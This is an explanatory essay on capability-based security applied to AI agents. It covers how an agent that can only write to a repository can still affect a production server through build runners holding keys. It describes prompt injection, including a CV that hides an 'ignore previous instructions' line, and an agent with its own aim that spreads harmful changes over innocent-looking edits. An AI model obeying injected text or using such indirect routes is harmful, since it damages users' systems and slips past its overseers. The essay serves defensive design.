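# Capability discipline and the indirect actions of AI agents

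## Agents, permissions and files that run later

Capability discipline is a rule for building computer systems under which a program can affect only the objects for which it holds a capability. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its use. The idea dates from the 1960s, when many people had begun to share one machine and operating-system designers needed to stop their programs from damaging each other's work. Designers of AI agents have recently adopted it. An agent reads text that strangers wrote and then acts on its user's files and accounts, so a short, explicit list of what it can affect looks attractive.

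Agents can write files that other programs later run. For example, an agent that can only edit a project's source code can still change the script that a deployment service will run tonight, using passwords the agent never held. Capability discipline limits what the agent does itself. It is harder to say how far it limits what the agent causes through the deployment service, and the answer depends largely on programs other than the agent.

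### How an agent acts

"AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, offers a working definition: a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user. The language model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, treats text in a fixed format as a request to read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. An agent's abilities therefore depend on which tools the harness provides and what access it runs them with.

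The most important tool for an agent that writes software is usually the shell, the command line from which a user can start nearly any program on the machine. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes how such agents run the code they generate, run tests and install packages. They often do this inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. A sandbox can protect the machine, but it may do little to protect a remote service for which the agent has a valid password.

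The shell also makes a list of tools a poor guide to what an agent can do. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and determined who had to take part in each. OpenCode, a coding agent, has a Plan mode that restricts its file-editing tool and a Build mode that does not. The agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes in both modes without the user's participation, because Plan mode left the shell in place. Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, has a Plan mode that does remove the shell, and it reduced the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76.

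### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of every document it reads as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting instructions where the model will read and follow them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect injection, because the attacker never touches the system and only writes something that it later processes. In direct injection, the user types the hostile text.

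The comparison in that title is with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one part as instruction and another as data. Training a model to give priority to its instructions helps, as does labelling outside text, but David C expects neither to fully solve the problem. He advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct use of every tool the model can call.

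OpenAI took a similar view of its browser agent, which clicks and types in the user's own browser. According to Fortune (2025), the company thought that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely to be fully solved. OpenAI has also described an injection, reported to it by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing. It concedes that filters between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch attacks this well developed.

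### Programs that run what they find

Software projects keep their files in a repository, a shared store that also records every change. Turning those files into a working service takes a series of commands: compile the code, run the tests, copy the result to a server. A build script is a file that lists such commands, and a build pipeline is the automated sequence that carries them out. GitHub, which hosts repositories, runs pipelines from workflow files. An event in the repository, such as a proposed change, triggers a workflow, and each of its jobs then runs in its own virtual machine or container. Services can also alert each other through a webhook, a message that one service sends to a chosen web address when something happens. GitHub's documentation lists triggering builds and deploying to a production server among the uses. (A production server is the machine that real customers depend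 on.)

The program or service that executes such a file is a runner. To deploy anything, a runner needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that another service accepts as proof that the holder may act. When a pipeline starts an AI agent as one of its steps, the agent may inherit the workflow's files, token permissions and outside credentials, as *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes. The more puzzling case is an agent outside the pipeline that has none of this access but writes a file that the pipeline will run.

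An artifact is a file or message that an agent produces and another program later runs or obeys. An indirect action is an effect that the agent causes through an artifact. Deployment services are one place where this happens. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) points out that what an agent writes remains after its session ends, and that ordinary tools on a developer's computer, such as editors, also execute files they find in a project. Those tools run outside any sandbox that confined the agent.

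Indirect actions can leak information as well as change things. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that wants a coding agent to build a program without seeing part of its source code. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, has to read the protected files. If the agent can edit the build instructions, it can make the build print those files, so forbidding the agent to open them achieves little unless it is also prevented from editing the instructions.

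Some deployed systems already restrict an agent's writes to files of this sort. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It needs the user's approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because those writes might alter its own permissions. It also needs approval to submit a workflow to run. The "autopilot" setting turns off these checks.

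### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The standard story about misplaced access long predates AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy recalls an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and gave it to the compiler. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

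No line of code had a bug in the usual sense. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file in the directory. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two sources of access it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Eventually, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

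Hardy argued that the compiler had two sources of access, the user who ran it and the licence on its own directory, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Such a program is a confused deputy because someone can get it to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

Ambient authority made the confusion possible. It is access that a program has because of who runs it or where it runs, and that nobody gave it for the task. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), define it as authority that a user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, which open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. On Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, a program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system decides whether to allow access based on the account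 the program runs under.

### Handing over the thing itself

A capability, by contrast, both refers to an object and grants access to it. *Early Capability Architectures* (Levy, 1984) traces the word to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT. In their system, each running computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a region of memory, and specifies which operations the holder may perform on it. A program refers to an object by the position of its capability in the list. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, maintains the list, so a program cannot invent an entry. When a program creates a subordinate program, the new one starts with an empty list, and its creator can copy into that list only capabilities the creator already holds.

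With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would start with one for the statistics file, and each user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for that file could not direct the debugging output there.

Unix already contains both styles, as Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), show with two commands that each copy one file to another:

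- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The first command gives `cp` two file names. `cp` has to be able to open any file its user might name, so it needs the user's access to the whole file system to copy one file. In the second, the shell opens both files before `cat` starts and passes them to it already open, so `cat` needs no other access. On an ordinary Unix machine, `cat` still runs with all of its user's access, but a capability system would remove the excess. Open files on Unix are close to being capabilities but don't fully qualify because, as Miller and colleagues note, the channels programs use to pass them around still depend on the older kind of permission check.

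Capability discipline aims to follow the principle of least authority, under which a program has only the authority its task requires. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the failure with a game of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but on a typical computer can also read the user's email. Coding agents are a worse case. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) observe that these agents routinely inherit the user's files, credentials and network access on installation, then take in text from repositories and issue trackers as though it were harmless. The principle is ambiguous about whether "authority" covers only what a program may do directly or also what it can get other programs to do, and the difference matters a great deal for agents.

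### The repository, the runner and the key

Suppose an agent has permission to write to a repository R but holds no credential for a production server P. A runner reads R whenever R changes, and it holds a key K that gives access to P.

Without ambient authority, the agent has only the capabilities to read and write R. It has no shell running under a user's account, no stored passwords and no network connection of its own. This helps because the agent can no longer find a copy of K in a forgotten file and connect to P by itself, as it might have in an ordinary installation. The path through the runner is unchanged, however, because the agent still has to write to R and the runner still has to use K to do their jobs.

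How much the agent can affect P this way depends on what the runner does with the things it reads. If the runner only copies one page of text from R to a fixed place on P, the agent controls the words on that page and nothing else on the server. If the runner executes a script from R and lets it use K, the agent can do to P whatever K permits, although it has never seen K. Hardy's repair does not obviously help, since nobody has passed a misleading name and the runner is using K on the server it was meant for. The script is closer to the Trojan horse, which Hardy mentions in passing as the companion problem, where a program run under ambient authority gets the access of whoever runs it.

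So the question is this. *Once the agent has no ambient authority, which effects on P remain possible, and what further conditions would rule them out?*

"Possible" must cover everything the agent could write to R, including files that run long after its session has ended. The further conditions might concern which files the runner will execute, what access it gives them, how much of P the key gives access to, or who inspects a change before it runs. They also have to leave the agent useful. Removing its access to R would fully protect P but leave the agent with no work to do.

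A solution must work both for an agent misled by hostile text and for one pursuing an aim that neither its user nor an attacker gave it. Most published work on agent security concentrates on attackers, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent can also do harm while trying to fulfil a harmless request, and *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* lists a misread task and a misfired output among the causes of an unwanted action. A filter for hostile text will not stop an agent with its own aim, because there is no hostile text to catch. Such an agent could also spread a change over several edits that look innocent.

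The simplest way to cover both is to ignore motive. Commey assumes that the adversary controls everything inside the sandbox, including the model and any code it writes, as if an injection had already succeeded completely. A limit on P that holds under this assumption holds regardless of why the agent wrote what it wrote. A success rate for one known injection, such as OpenAI's one in two, helps estimate how often an agent will go wrong, but it does not limit what happens to P when one does.

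## The difference between permission and authority

Without ambient authority, the agent starts with capabilities to read and write R and holds nothing else. Whether it could ever obtain a capability to P depends on how programs acquire capabilities in the first place. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, describes a model in which programs, files and services are all objects, and one object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. Miller gives the objects human names. Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways:

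- By initial conditions: Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- By parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment no other object refers to Carol.
- By endowment: Alice, who already holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob with that reference built in.
- By introduction: Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains the one to Carol.

Bob can also drop or rearrange references, but this never produces a new one. So unless Bob started with the reference to Carol or created Carol, it must have come from an object that already held it. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no references between them stay separate permanently. If a few objects link the groups, anything that passes between the groups depends on what those objects do.

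The early capability operating system Cal-TSS lacked this property. Miller notes that in Cal-TSS, Alice could give Bob access to Carol without having any access to Bob. Under that rule, which Miller's model excludes, the runner could give the agent a capability to P with no channel between them.

### Data, code and keys

The agent and the runner do share R, and whether R can carry a reference from one to the other depends on what it can hold. Miller reserves "capability" for references to things that are not data. Data gives information but no access. A program can have any number it can work out, whether that number is 7 or somebody's private key.

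Code, whether text or compiled instructions, is data that describes how an object would behave. It has no effect until a loader, the part of the system that turns code into a running program, makes an object from it. An agent that holds no reference to P can therefore still write a script with an instruction to replace the files on P. The script contains P's name, but whether the running program can use that name to reach P depends on the references the program holds.

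The key K does not fit neatly into this scheme because it is normally a string of characters, which makes it data, yet anyone who knows it can use P. Miller's own design for distributed systems also relies on data that gives access to whoever knows it. When two objects are on different machines, no shared operating system can guard a list of capabilities for them. A reference to a remote object therefore includes a long random number, and the remote machine accepts messages for the object from anyone who presents that number. The number works as a capability because nobody can guess it, so a program can obtain it only by communicating with another program that has it.

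So R must contain no secrets, as well as no capabilities in the strict sense. If the runner saved a log containing K to R, the agent would know K and, if it had a network connection, could use P directly. Suppose from here on that R holds only data, none of which works as a key.

### Direct rights and indirect effects

Permission is what a program may do directly to objects it can access. Authority is every effect a program can cause, directly or through the behaviour of other programs. Miller illustrates the difference with the Unix file that lists user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but he can send messages to Alice, who writes whatever text he requests, so he has authority to write to it. Bob's authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour, and he would lose it if Alice began to refuse his requests.

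Alan Karp gives a more familiar case in *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a thread on a mailing list about capabilities. In his example, only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page, but the server shows its contents to every visitor. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp adds that a program's authority changes when the object it calls starts to behave differently, even if the program's permissions stay the same. Someone who reconfigures the runner can therefore increase the agent's authority over P without changing any of the agent's permissions, and whoever granted those permissions may never find out.

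Permission also depends on where one draws the line between a platform, which sets the rules, and the programs that run on it. For example, an agent's harness might offer a tool for publishing a web page. If the operating system is the platform, only the harness has permission to use the network, and the agent has authority through the harness. If the harness is the platform, the agent has permission to call the tool. The agent can publish the page in both cases. Miller concludes that permission is relative to a frame of reference and authority is not.

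Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), which is about how information leaks. Bishop and Snyder call a transfer *de jure* if a user gets information by using a direct right to read it, and *de facto* if the user gets the information, usually with other people's help, without necessarily getting the right. In their example, Baker cannot read File 3, but Charlie can, and both can use a shared mailbox file. Baker asks Charlie to copy File 3 into the mailbox and reads it there. This is not quite as good as reading the file itself, because Baker depends on Charlie to make a full and accurate copy and will not see later changes. A third user, Abel, who can take over Baker's rights, can read the copy too, although Charlie may have meant it only for Baker.

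### Miller's seven sets

Suppose the policy is that the agent must never affect P. To check it, we need a set of all the pairs "X can affect Y" that might come true, so that we can look for "the agent can affect P" among them. Miller compares seven candidates for this set. In the table, "topology" means the pattern of who holds a reference to what.

| Set | What it contains | How hard to compute | Safe to rely on |
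|---|---|---|---|
| CP | Current permissions | Trivial | No |
| EP | Permissions that programs will eventually get | Intractable | No |
| BP | Bound on EP that uses some programs' behaviour | "Interesting" | No |
| TP | Bound on EP from topology only | Easy | No |
| EA | Authority that programs will eventually have | Intractable | Yes |
| BA | Bound on EA that uses some programs' behaviour | "Interesting" | Yes |
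| TA | Bound on EA from topology only | Easy | Yes |

The sets nest as follows, where ⊆ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left:

- CP ⊆ EP ⊆ BP ⊆ TP
- EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA
- EP ⊆ EA, BP ⊆ BA and TP ⊆ TA

EP and EA depend on everything that every program will do, so nobody can calculate them exactly in general. The bounds are larger sets that certainly contain them. A topology-only bound assumes that every program does the worst its references allow. A behaviour-based bound assumes the same of most programs, but uses what is known about the few that somebody has good reason to rely on.

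Miller calls a set "safe" if a pair's absence from it means that the effect cannot happen. All the permission sets, including TP, fail this test because they leave out indirect effects, however pessimistic they are about direct ones. TA passes, but it rejects many arrangements that would do no harm. Miller favours BA as the smallest safe set that anyone can compute. That holds when the programs one relies on are simple enough to analyse. When they are not, the table's label "interesting" does not reflect how much work the analysis takes.

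### The calculation for P

Bishop and Snyder built on the take-grant model, which is convenient for calculating the topology-only bounds. It represents a system as a diagram of arrows, each labelled with one or more rights. Besides "read" and "write", these rights include "take", which lets its holder copy any right the target has, and "grant", which lets its holder give the target any right the holder has.

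In the example, the agent can read and write R. The runner can read R and use K to write to P. No path of take and grant arrows connects the agent to the runner, and any new objects the agent creates connect only to the agent, so they don't provide one. TP therefore excludes the agent's access to P, as do its subsets CP, EP and BP. The agent never gains permission over P, however long the system runs and whatever the agent writes. This depends on the assumption that R can't store capabilities. If it could, the runner might leave its capability to P there for the agent to pick up, and TP would have to include the agent's access to P.

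For authority, Bishop and Snyder give four rules for the ways information can move through the diagram. They state them for reading, then observe that swapping "read" and "write" throughout gives the rules for sending information to someone. Two steps connect the agent to P:

1. The agent can write R, and the runner can read R, so in effect the agent can write to the runner.
2. The agent can in effect write to the runner, and the runner can write to P, so in effect the agent can write to P.

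TA therefore includes P. Bishop and Snyder prove that the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, so it is fast even for a large system. It assumes that everybody along the path cooperates fully, which they call prudent but perhaps not very realistic. They suggest counting the collaborators that a transfer needs, because a large number would be harder to recruit. Here the only collaborator is the runner, which doesn't have to be recruited because it reads R automatically.

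BA depends on what the runner does with the file, which is easier to see if we divide P into parts. Miller represents limited access to an object as ordinary access to a smaller object with the limit built in, so we can treat the text of one web page on P as a separate object.

For the runner that only copies a page of text, BA contains that text and nothing else on P. TA contains everything that K permits, because it does not depend on the runner's code. An analyst who knows the code can rule out nearly all of TA. The page may still have further effects if visitors' browsers execute scripts in it or another agent treats it as instructions, and BA must include those effects too.

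The runner that executes a script with K breaks none of the rules about references. It held K, created a new program, and included K in the endowment, meaning the references and credentials that a program gets when it starts. The agent supplied only data. BA is then as large as K allows, and studying the runner more closely will not reduce it, because the runner simply runs whatever it finds in R, which may be a file the agent has not written yet. One therefore has to assume the worst about the script and use the topology-only bound for a program that starts with K. The bound can shrink only if the endowment shrinks and the script gets nothing beyond its endowment, a property called loader isolation.

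Configuration files can fall anywhere between these cases. If the runner reads a file from R and uses it to choose one of three fixed deployments, BA contains the effects of those three. If a later version of the runner also accepts a command to run after deployment, BA is as large as it was for the script.

### Why some systems have no computable bound

Miller's table lists TP as easy to compute, which is true of capability rules but not of every access control system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied systems that keep rights in an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. The system's designer supplies commands, each of which checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked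 whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that lacked it. If none could, they called the starting matrix safe for that right.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof constructs a matrix that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and an "own" right from each square to the next records their order. The rights that a square holds to itself record the symbol on it and, if the machine is there, the machine's state. Commands carry out the machine's moves and add a row whenever it needs more tape. A particular right appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for all machines whether that will happen.

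Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected two errors in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, neither of which overturns its main result. They also showed that the result holds for what they consider a more natural question, whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. The original definition compares the cell with its contents just before the change, so deleting a right and then restoring it counts as a leak.

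Safety is decidable in the take-grant model because its designer can't invent commands. The model has four fixed rules: take a right, grant a right, create an object, and remove a right. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published a system in 1976 whose safety they could decide in time proportional to its size. Removing rights never helps anyone in this model, so the analysis can ignore it, but that isn't enough by itself to make safety decidable. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* list the problem as undecidable even for monotonic systems, in which rights only accumulate.

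Creation seems to matter more. In the Turing machine proof, new rows provide the unlimited tape. Harrison and colleagues found that the problem becomes decidable for systems that cannot create anything, though solving it still takes a great deal of computation. In the take-grant model, new objects connect to the older ones only through the program that created them. Bishop and Snyder's proof can therefore substitute the creator for everything it creates, and the paths in the original diagram determine the answer.

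The 1976 result means that designers can easily choose rules under which nobody can decide safety, and Harrison and colleagues said much the same. Miller complains that people often take it to mean that nobody can ever decide safety. The result doesn't prevent anyone from calculating what an agent could reach under capability rules.

Their method is also limited here because it covers only permissions and deliberately leaves out what programs do with them. They also advise removing trustworthy subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right could leak, since otherwise the answer is trivially yes. Following that advice would be a serious mistake for the agent and P. The agent can reach P only through the runner, and one might well remove the runner from the matrix because one trusts it never to give K away.

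### A formal version of authority

Miller gave these definitions in words. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, restated them for a small object-oriented programming language and worked out how the bounds relate to each other. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, reproduces the formulas. Write σ for the state of the running program, meaning which objects exist and what each one refers to. For an object o:

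- CP(σ, o) contains o itself, every object that o's fields refer to and, while o is executing a method, every object that the method's variables refer to.
- EP(σ, o) is the union of CP(σ′, o) over every state σ′ that the program can reach from σ, keeping only objects that already exist in σ.
- CA(σ, o), the current authority, contains an object o′ if o can make a method call, using only objects for which it has permission, after which some field of o′ has a different value.
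- EA(σ, o) is the union of CA(σ′, o) over the same reachable states, again keeping only objects that exist in σ.

The behaviour-based bounds take the union over every state consistent with a partial description of what the program does, and the topology-only bounds take it over every state that any execution could produce. If the description fits the program, each of these sets of states contains the one before it, so the bounds nest as Miller said.

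Koepe's example of the difference includes an object that has permission without authority. It holds a reference to a counter but can never change it, because the object's only method does nothing. This conflicts with Miller's claim, repeated in *Permity*, that permission never exceeds authority (EP ⊆ EA). They disagree because Koepe treats the holder's own code as known and Miller does not. Miller's version suits agents better, since nobody can say in advance which of its permitted calls an agent will make.

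The formal definition has a more serious problem with artifacts. Koepe's definition counts a change only if it happens during the call. The agent's write to R finishes immediately, and the runner reads R later in a separate call, so the agent's current authority does not include the change to P. Looking at later states does not help, because the agent's calls in those states also change only R. Applied literally, the definition would miss every indirect action that goes through a stored file. One could repair this by modelling the runner as part of the write operation. Bishop and Snyder's rules avoid the problem because they connect a writer to a reader regardless of how much time passes between the write and the read. The restriction to existing objects also leaves out a server that the pipeline will create next week.

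All of these definitions cover only overt causation, in which one program affects another through channels that the system's rules provide. Miller sets aside covert channels, such as one program signalling to another by varying how busy it keeps the processor. Murray's thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties*, states a similar assumption, that objects can directly influence each other only through overt interactions. For changes to P, excluding covert channels probably matters little at first, because an ordinary runner does not respond to such signals, though a script that the agent wrote earlier might. Covert channels matter more when the concern is that secrets will leak.

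### Least permission and least authority

Miller's analysis supports a weaker claim than the common one that capabilities enforce the principle of least authority. A platform can only grant or withhold permissions. Since effects travel along references, this enforces TA, which is useful because the agent cannot affect P if no path leads from it to P. Any tighter limit depends on how the programs along the path behave, even if a machine-checked proof shows that the platform follows its rules.

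The ambiguity in that principle goes back to the older principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Miller finds it unclear whether they meant least permission or least authority, and thinks the difference is enormous. The agent in the example has permission only for R, which its job requires, so it satisfies least permission. But its authority may extend to everything K permits, even if the job is to correct a spelling mistake.

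Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens raise a related objection to relying on topology. In *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (2016), they call the topology-only bound on authority "fundamentally insufficient" for reasoning about programs written with capabilities. They propose a stronger characterisation that implies the topology-only bound, and use it to reason about several non-trivial examples.

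Looking only at permissions can also make a capability system seem weaker than it is. Miller's main example is the caretaker, a pattern that Redell described in 1974. Alice wants to lend Bob access to Carol and be able to withdraw it later. She creates a small forwarding object that passes messages to Carol until Alice switches it off, and she gives Bob a reference to it. Because Bob's permission to use the forwarder never changes, some researchers concluded that capability systems could not revoke access. Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to access Carol. Bob would not be on the list, even while using Carol through the forwarder. Miller concludes that analyzing permissions alone can fail without any attacker or accident, when users are following good security practice.

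A forwarder could also reduce the agent's authority over P. Instead of a capability to write anywhere in R, the agent would get a capability to a small program that accepts changes to the page's text and refuses changes to scripts. BA would then shrink to the page's text, even with a runner that executes scripts, as long as the runner treats the text as text. Such a program can be short enough to check by reading it. It is harder to ensure that its list of scripts includes every file in R that the runner, or anything the runner starts, might execute.

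## Who gives a file its authority when it runs

A script in R has no effect on P until some program runs it, and what it can do then depends on how that program starts it. Miller reduces the many ways of starting a program to one operation, which works as follows:

1. The caller gives the loader some code, which may come from anyone.
2. The caller also gives the loader an endowment, a table that matches names used in the code to references.
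3. The loader creates a program that behaves as the code describes, and returns a reference to it. At that moment no other reference to the new program exists.

Suppose the agent writes a script with an instruction to replace the front page on `server`. The caller decides, through its table, what that name refers to. If the table matches `server` to P, the script changes P. If it matches `server` to a test machine, the script changes that machine instead. If the table has no entry for `server`, the instruction fails.

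Loader isolation is the property that a newly loaded program has only the access its endowment lists. Miller sets the standard by comparison with an interpreter, an ordinary program that reads code and carries it out piece by piece. If the interpreter uses only the code, the endowment and any messages that arrive, the code cannot reach anything else. Real loaders usually run the code directly on the processor for speed, and they satisfy loader isolation if nothing they start can do more than it could under that interpreter. A caller can then run code without understanding it, and can withhold any access by leaving it out of the endowment.

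### Magic names

A magic name is a name in the code that the loader connects to a source of access outside the endowment. The caller can't withhold this access because the caller never supplied it. How much this matters depends on what the name provides. The loader for E, the programming language in Miller's thesis, supplies `true` and `false` without any entry in the table, but these don't let a program affect anything. Miller calls this "mostly harmless" but would still like it fixed.

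Machine instructions can be magic names too. In 1974 Popek and Goldberg worked out when one computer can safely imitate several. Some instructions are sensitive, meaning they affect or depend on something outside the program's own memory and registers. If every sensitive instruction stops an ordinary program and passes control to the supervisor, the supervisor can decide what happens next. If a sensitive instruction runs without passing control, the program has access that nobody gave it. Miller treats Popek and Goldberg's condition as the hardware counterpart of loader isolation.

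### Why Unix fails the test and KeyKOS passes

On Unix, a running program calls `execve` to replace itself with another. It passes the name of a program file, a list of arguments and a list of text settings called the environment. The new program also receives much that isn't in these lists. According to Ubuntu's *execve* manual page, the user and group identities normally stay the same, most other process attributes carry over, and open files stay open unless the caller has marked them to close.

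The user identity matters most, because it brings the account's ambient authority. Even if the caller passes no arguments, empties the environment and closes every open file, the new program can still read the account's stored passwords. For this reason, Miller counts Unix's system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, as magic names.

A Unix file can also affect the access it runs with. If a program file has the set-user-ID mark, it runs with the access of the file's owner, which may exceed the caller's. Linux ignores this mark on scripts, and a caller can disable its effect, so it is not the agent's easiest route to P. But the first line of a script names the interpreter that should run it, and that interpreter may itself be a script, up to four levels deep. The agent can therefore influence which program loads its file, as well as what the file contains.

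Tymshare, the company whose compiler overwrote its billing file, began developing the capability operating system KeyKOS in 1975. The system was running commercial applications by 1983. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, describes how it keeps capabilities, which it calls keys, separate from code and data. The system stores code and data only in pages of memory and keys only in nodes, which hold sixteen each. A program refers to its keys by slot number, and only the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles the keys themselves.

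To start a program in KeyKOS, the caller takes a fresh domain (roughly a Unix process), attaches memory containing the code, and puts keys in its slots. The new program has no list of the system's files to search, because the kernel does not deal with file names. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, states that, as a consequence, A cannot communicate with B if A has no key for B. A program can receive up to four keys in a message, but it does not inherit the sender's access.

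EROS is a later system with a similar design. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* also describes invoking capabilities as the only way to reach an object. In both systems, a system call lets a program use only the authority it already holds, so both designs satisfy Miller's test. Proofs about EROS and the newer seL4 address whether a particular kernel follows its design.

### Running a stranger's program

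*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who wants to run somebody else's program, the service, on private data. The service could harm the customer by giving wrong results or by passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical cure for wrong results short of certifying the program. Wrong results would at least give the customer evidence, whereas a leak might leave none. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

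The service could leak data in several ways. It could remember the data until its owner next calls, or write it to a file that the owner collects later. It could also encode a few bits in the bill, or use a covert channel such as the load it puts on the machine. Lampson classes files separately, as storage that a confined program can write and an unconfined one can read, perhaps much later. R is storage of this kind, but the concern here is what the reader then does to P.

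Factories solve the overt part of the problem, which leaves out covert channels. In Miller's example, Max has written a calculator and wants to keep its code private, while Cassie wants to use it on her finances without Max learning about them. Both rely on the same factory maker:

1. Max gives the factory maker his code and no references. It returns a factory that contains only the code.
2. The factory carries a mark that only the factory maker can apply. Cassie checks for the mark before accepting the factory.
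3. Cassie asks the factory for a calculator and supplies the endowment. The factory passes Max's code and Cassie's endowment to the loader.

Cassie now knows that all the calculator's access came from her, and Max knows that she cannot read his code. If she makes two calculators, they can't communicate unless she connects them. Miller compares this to buying a calculator in a box before the days of wireless, when the customer could see that no wires came out of it.

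Factories in working systems are less strict, because a useful program may need something from its author. A KeyKOS factory can contain the author's own keys. Some are sensory keys, which permit only reading, as does any key fetched through them. Rajunas and colleagues call any other key to an outside object a "hole", and a customer can ask whether a factory has holes beyond an approved set. In *Computer security system*, the patent on this design, Hardy extends the check to keys that the factory could use indirectly. Hardy also explains that an ordinary capability system could stop unauthorised access, but a user who gave an application access to data still had to trust the application's author not to steal a copy.

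The equivalent in EROS is the constructor. According to Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, a developer installs the program's initial capabilities and then seals the constructor so that nobody can add more. Before creating a program, a user can query the constructor to check whether the program would have any capability to the outside world that the user did not provide. This check takes the same short time whatever the program's size. A fake constructor could return a false answer, so the user first checks that the constructor is genuine by querying the metaconstructor, the system service that creates all genuine constructors. An attacker who substituted both could still deceive the user. Constructors can also build non-confined programs, as Shapiro (2021) points out in *Constructors vs. GNU*, so the user has to check whether a program would be confined.

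All of this depends on Cassie starting the calculator herself. If Max offers one already running on his website, she cannot see what it is connected to. In Miller's terms, a program that Cassie starts in an environment she chooses is a controlled subject, and a program that was already running is an uncontrolled subject. She can still limit what she gives an uncontrolled subject, but she cannot take away what it already had.

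In the example with P, the runner had K before the agent arrived. The runner is an uncontrolled subject to whoever confines the agent. The script is a controlled subject, but the runner's owner controls it, so even someone who limits the agent carefully may have no say over the access the agent's script receives.

### The argument, premise by premise

These pieces give a reason to think that capability discipline can limit indirect actions:

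1. The agent can act only through the capabilities it holds, and these reach only R.
2. R contains only data, so an artifact in R conveys no capability.
3. Whoever loads the artifact chooses its endowment, and the loaded program has no other access.
4. Therefore, by having its artifact loaded, the agent gains only what the endowment adds.

Capability discipline applied to the agent secures the first premise. The second depends on what people and programs store in R, and the third on the runner. The third can easily fail. If a workflow file names a credential and the runner supplies it without checking whether that file should have it, the agent has chosen part of its own endowment.

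"What the endowment adds" can be more than it seems. An endowment may include a directory that contains further capabilities, or permission to write a file that another program will load. To find the full effect, start with the agent's own capabilities and keep adding endowments until there are no more to add:

- S₀ = the capabilities the agent holds
- Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ, plus any capability that a program holding Sₖ could obtain, plus the endowment of any program whose code it could write

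For example, suppose the runner executes the agent's build script without K but lets it write to a folder of shared tools, and a nightly release job runs one of those tools with K. The first round adds access to the folder, and the second adds K. Nobody gave K to anything in R, and someone who checked only the build script's endowment would miss this route to K.

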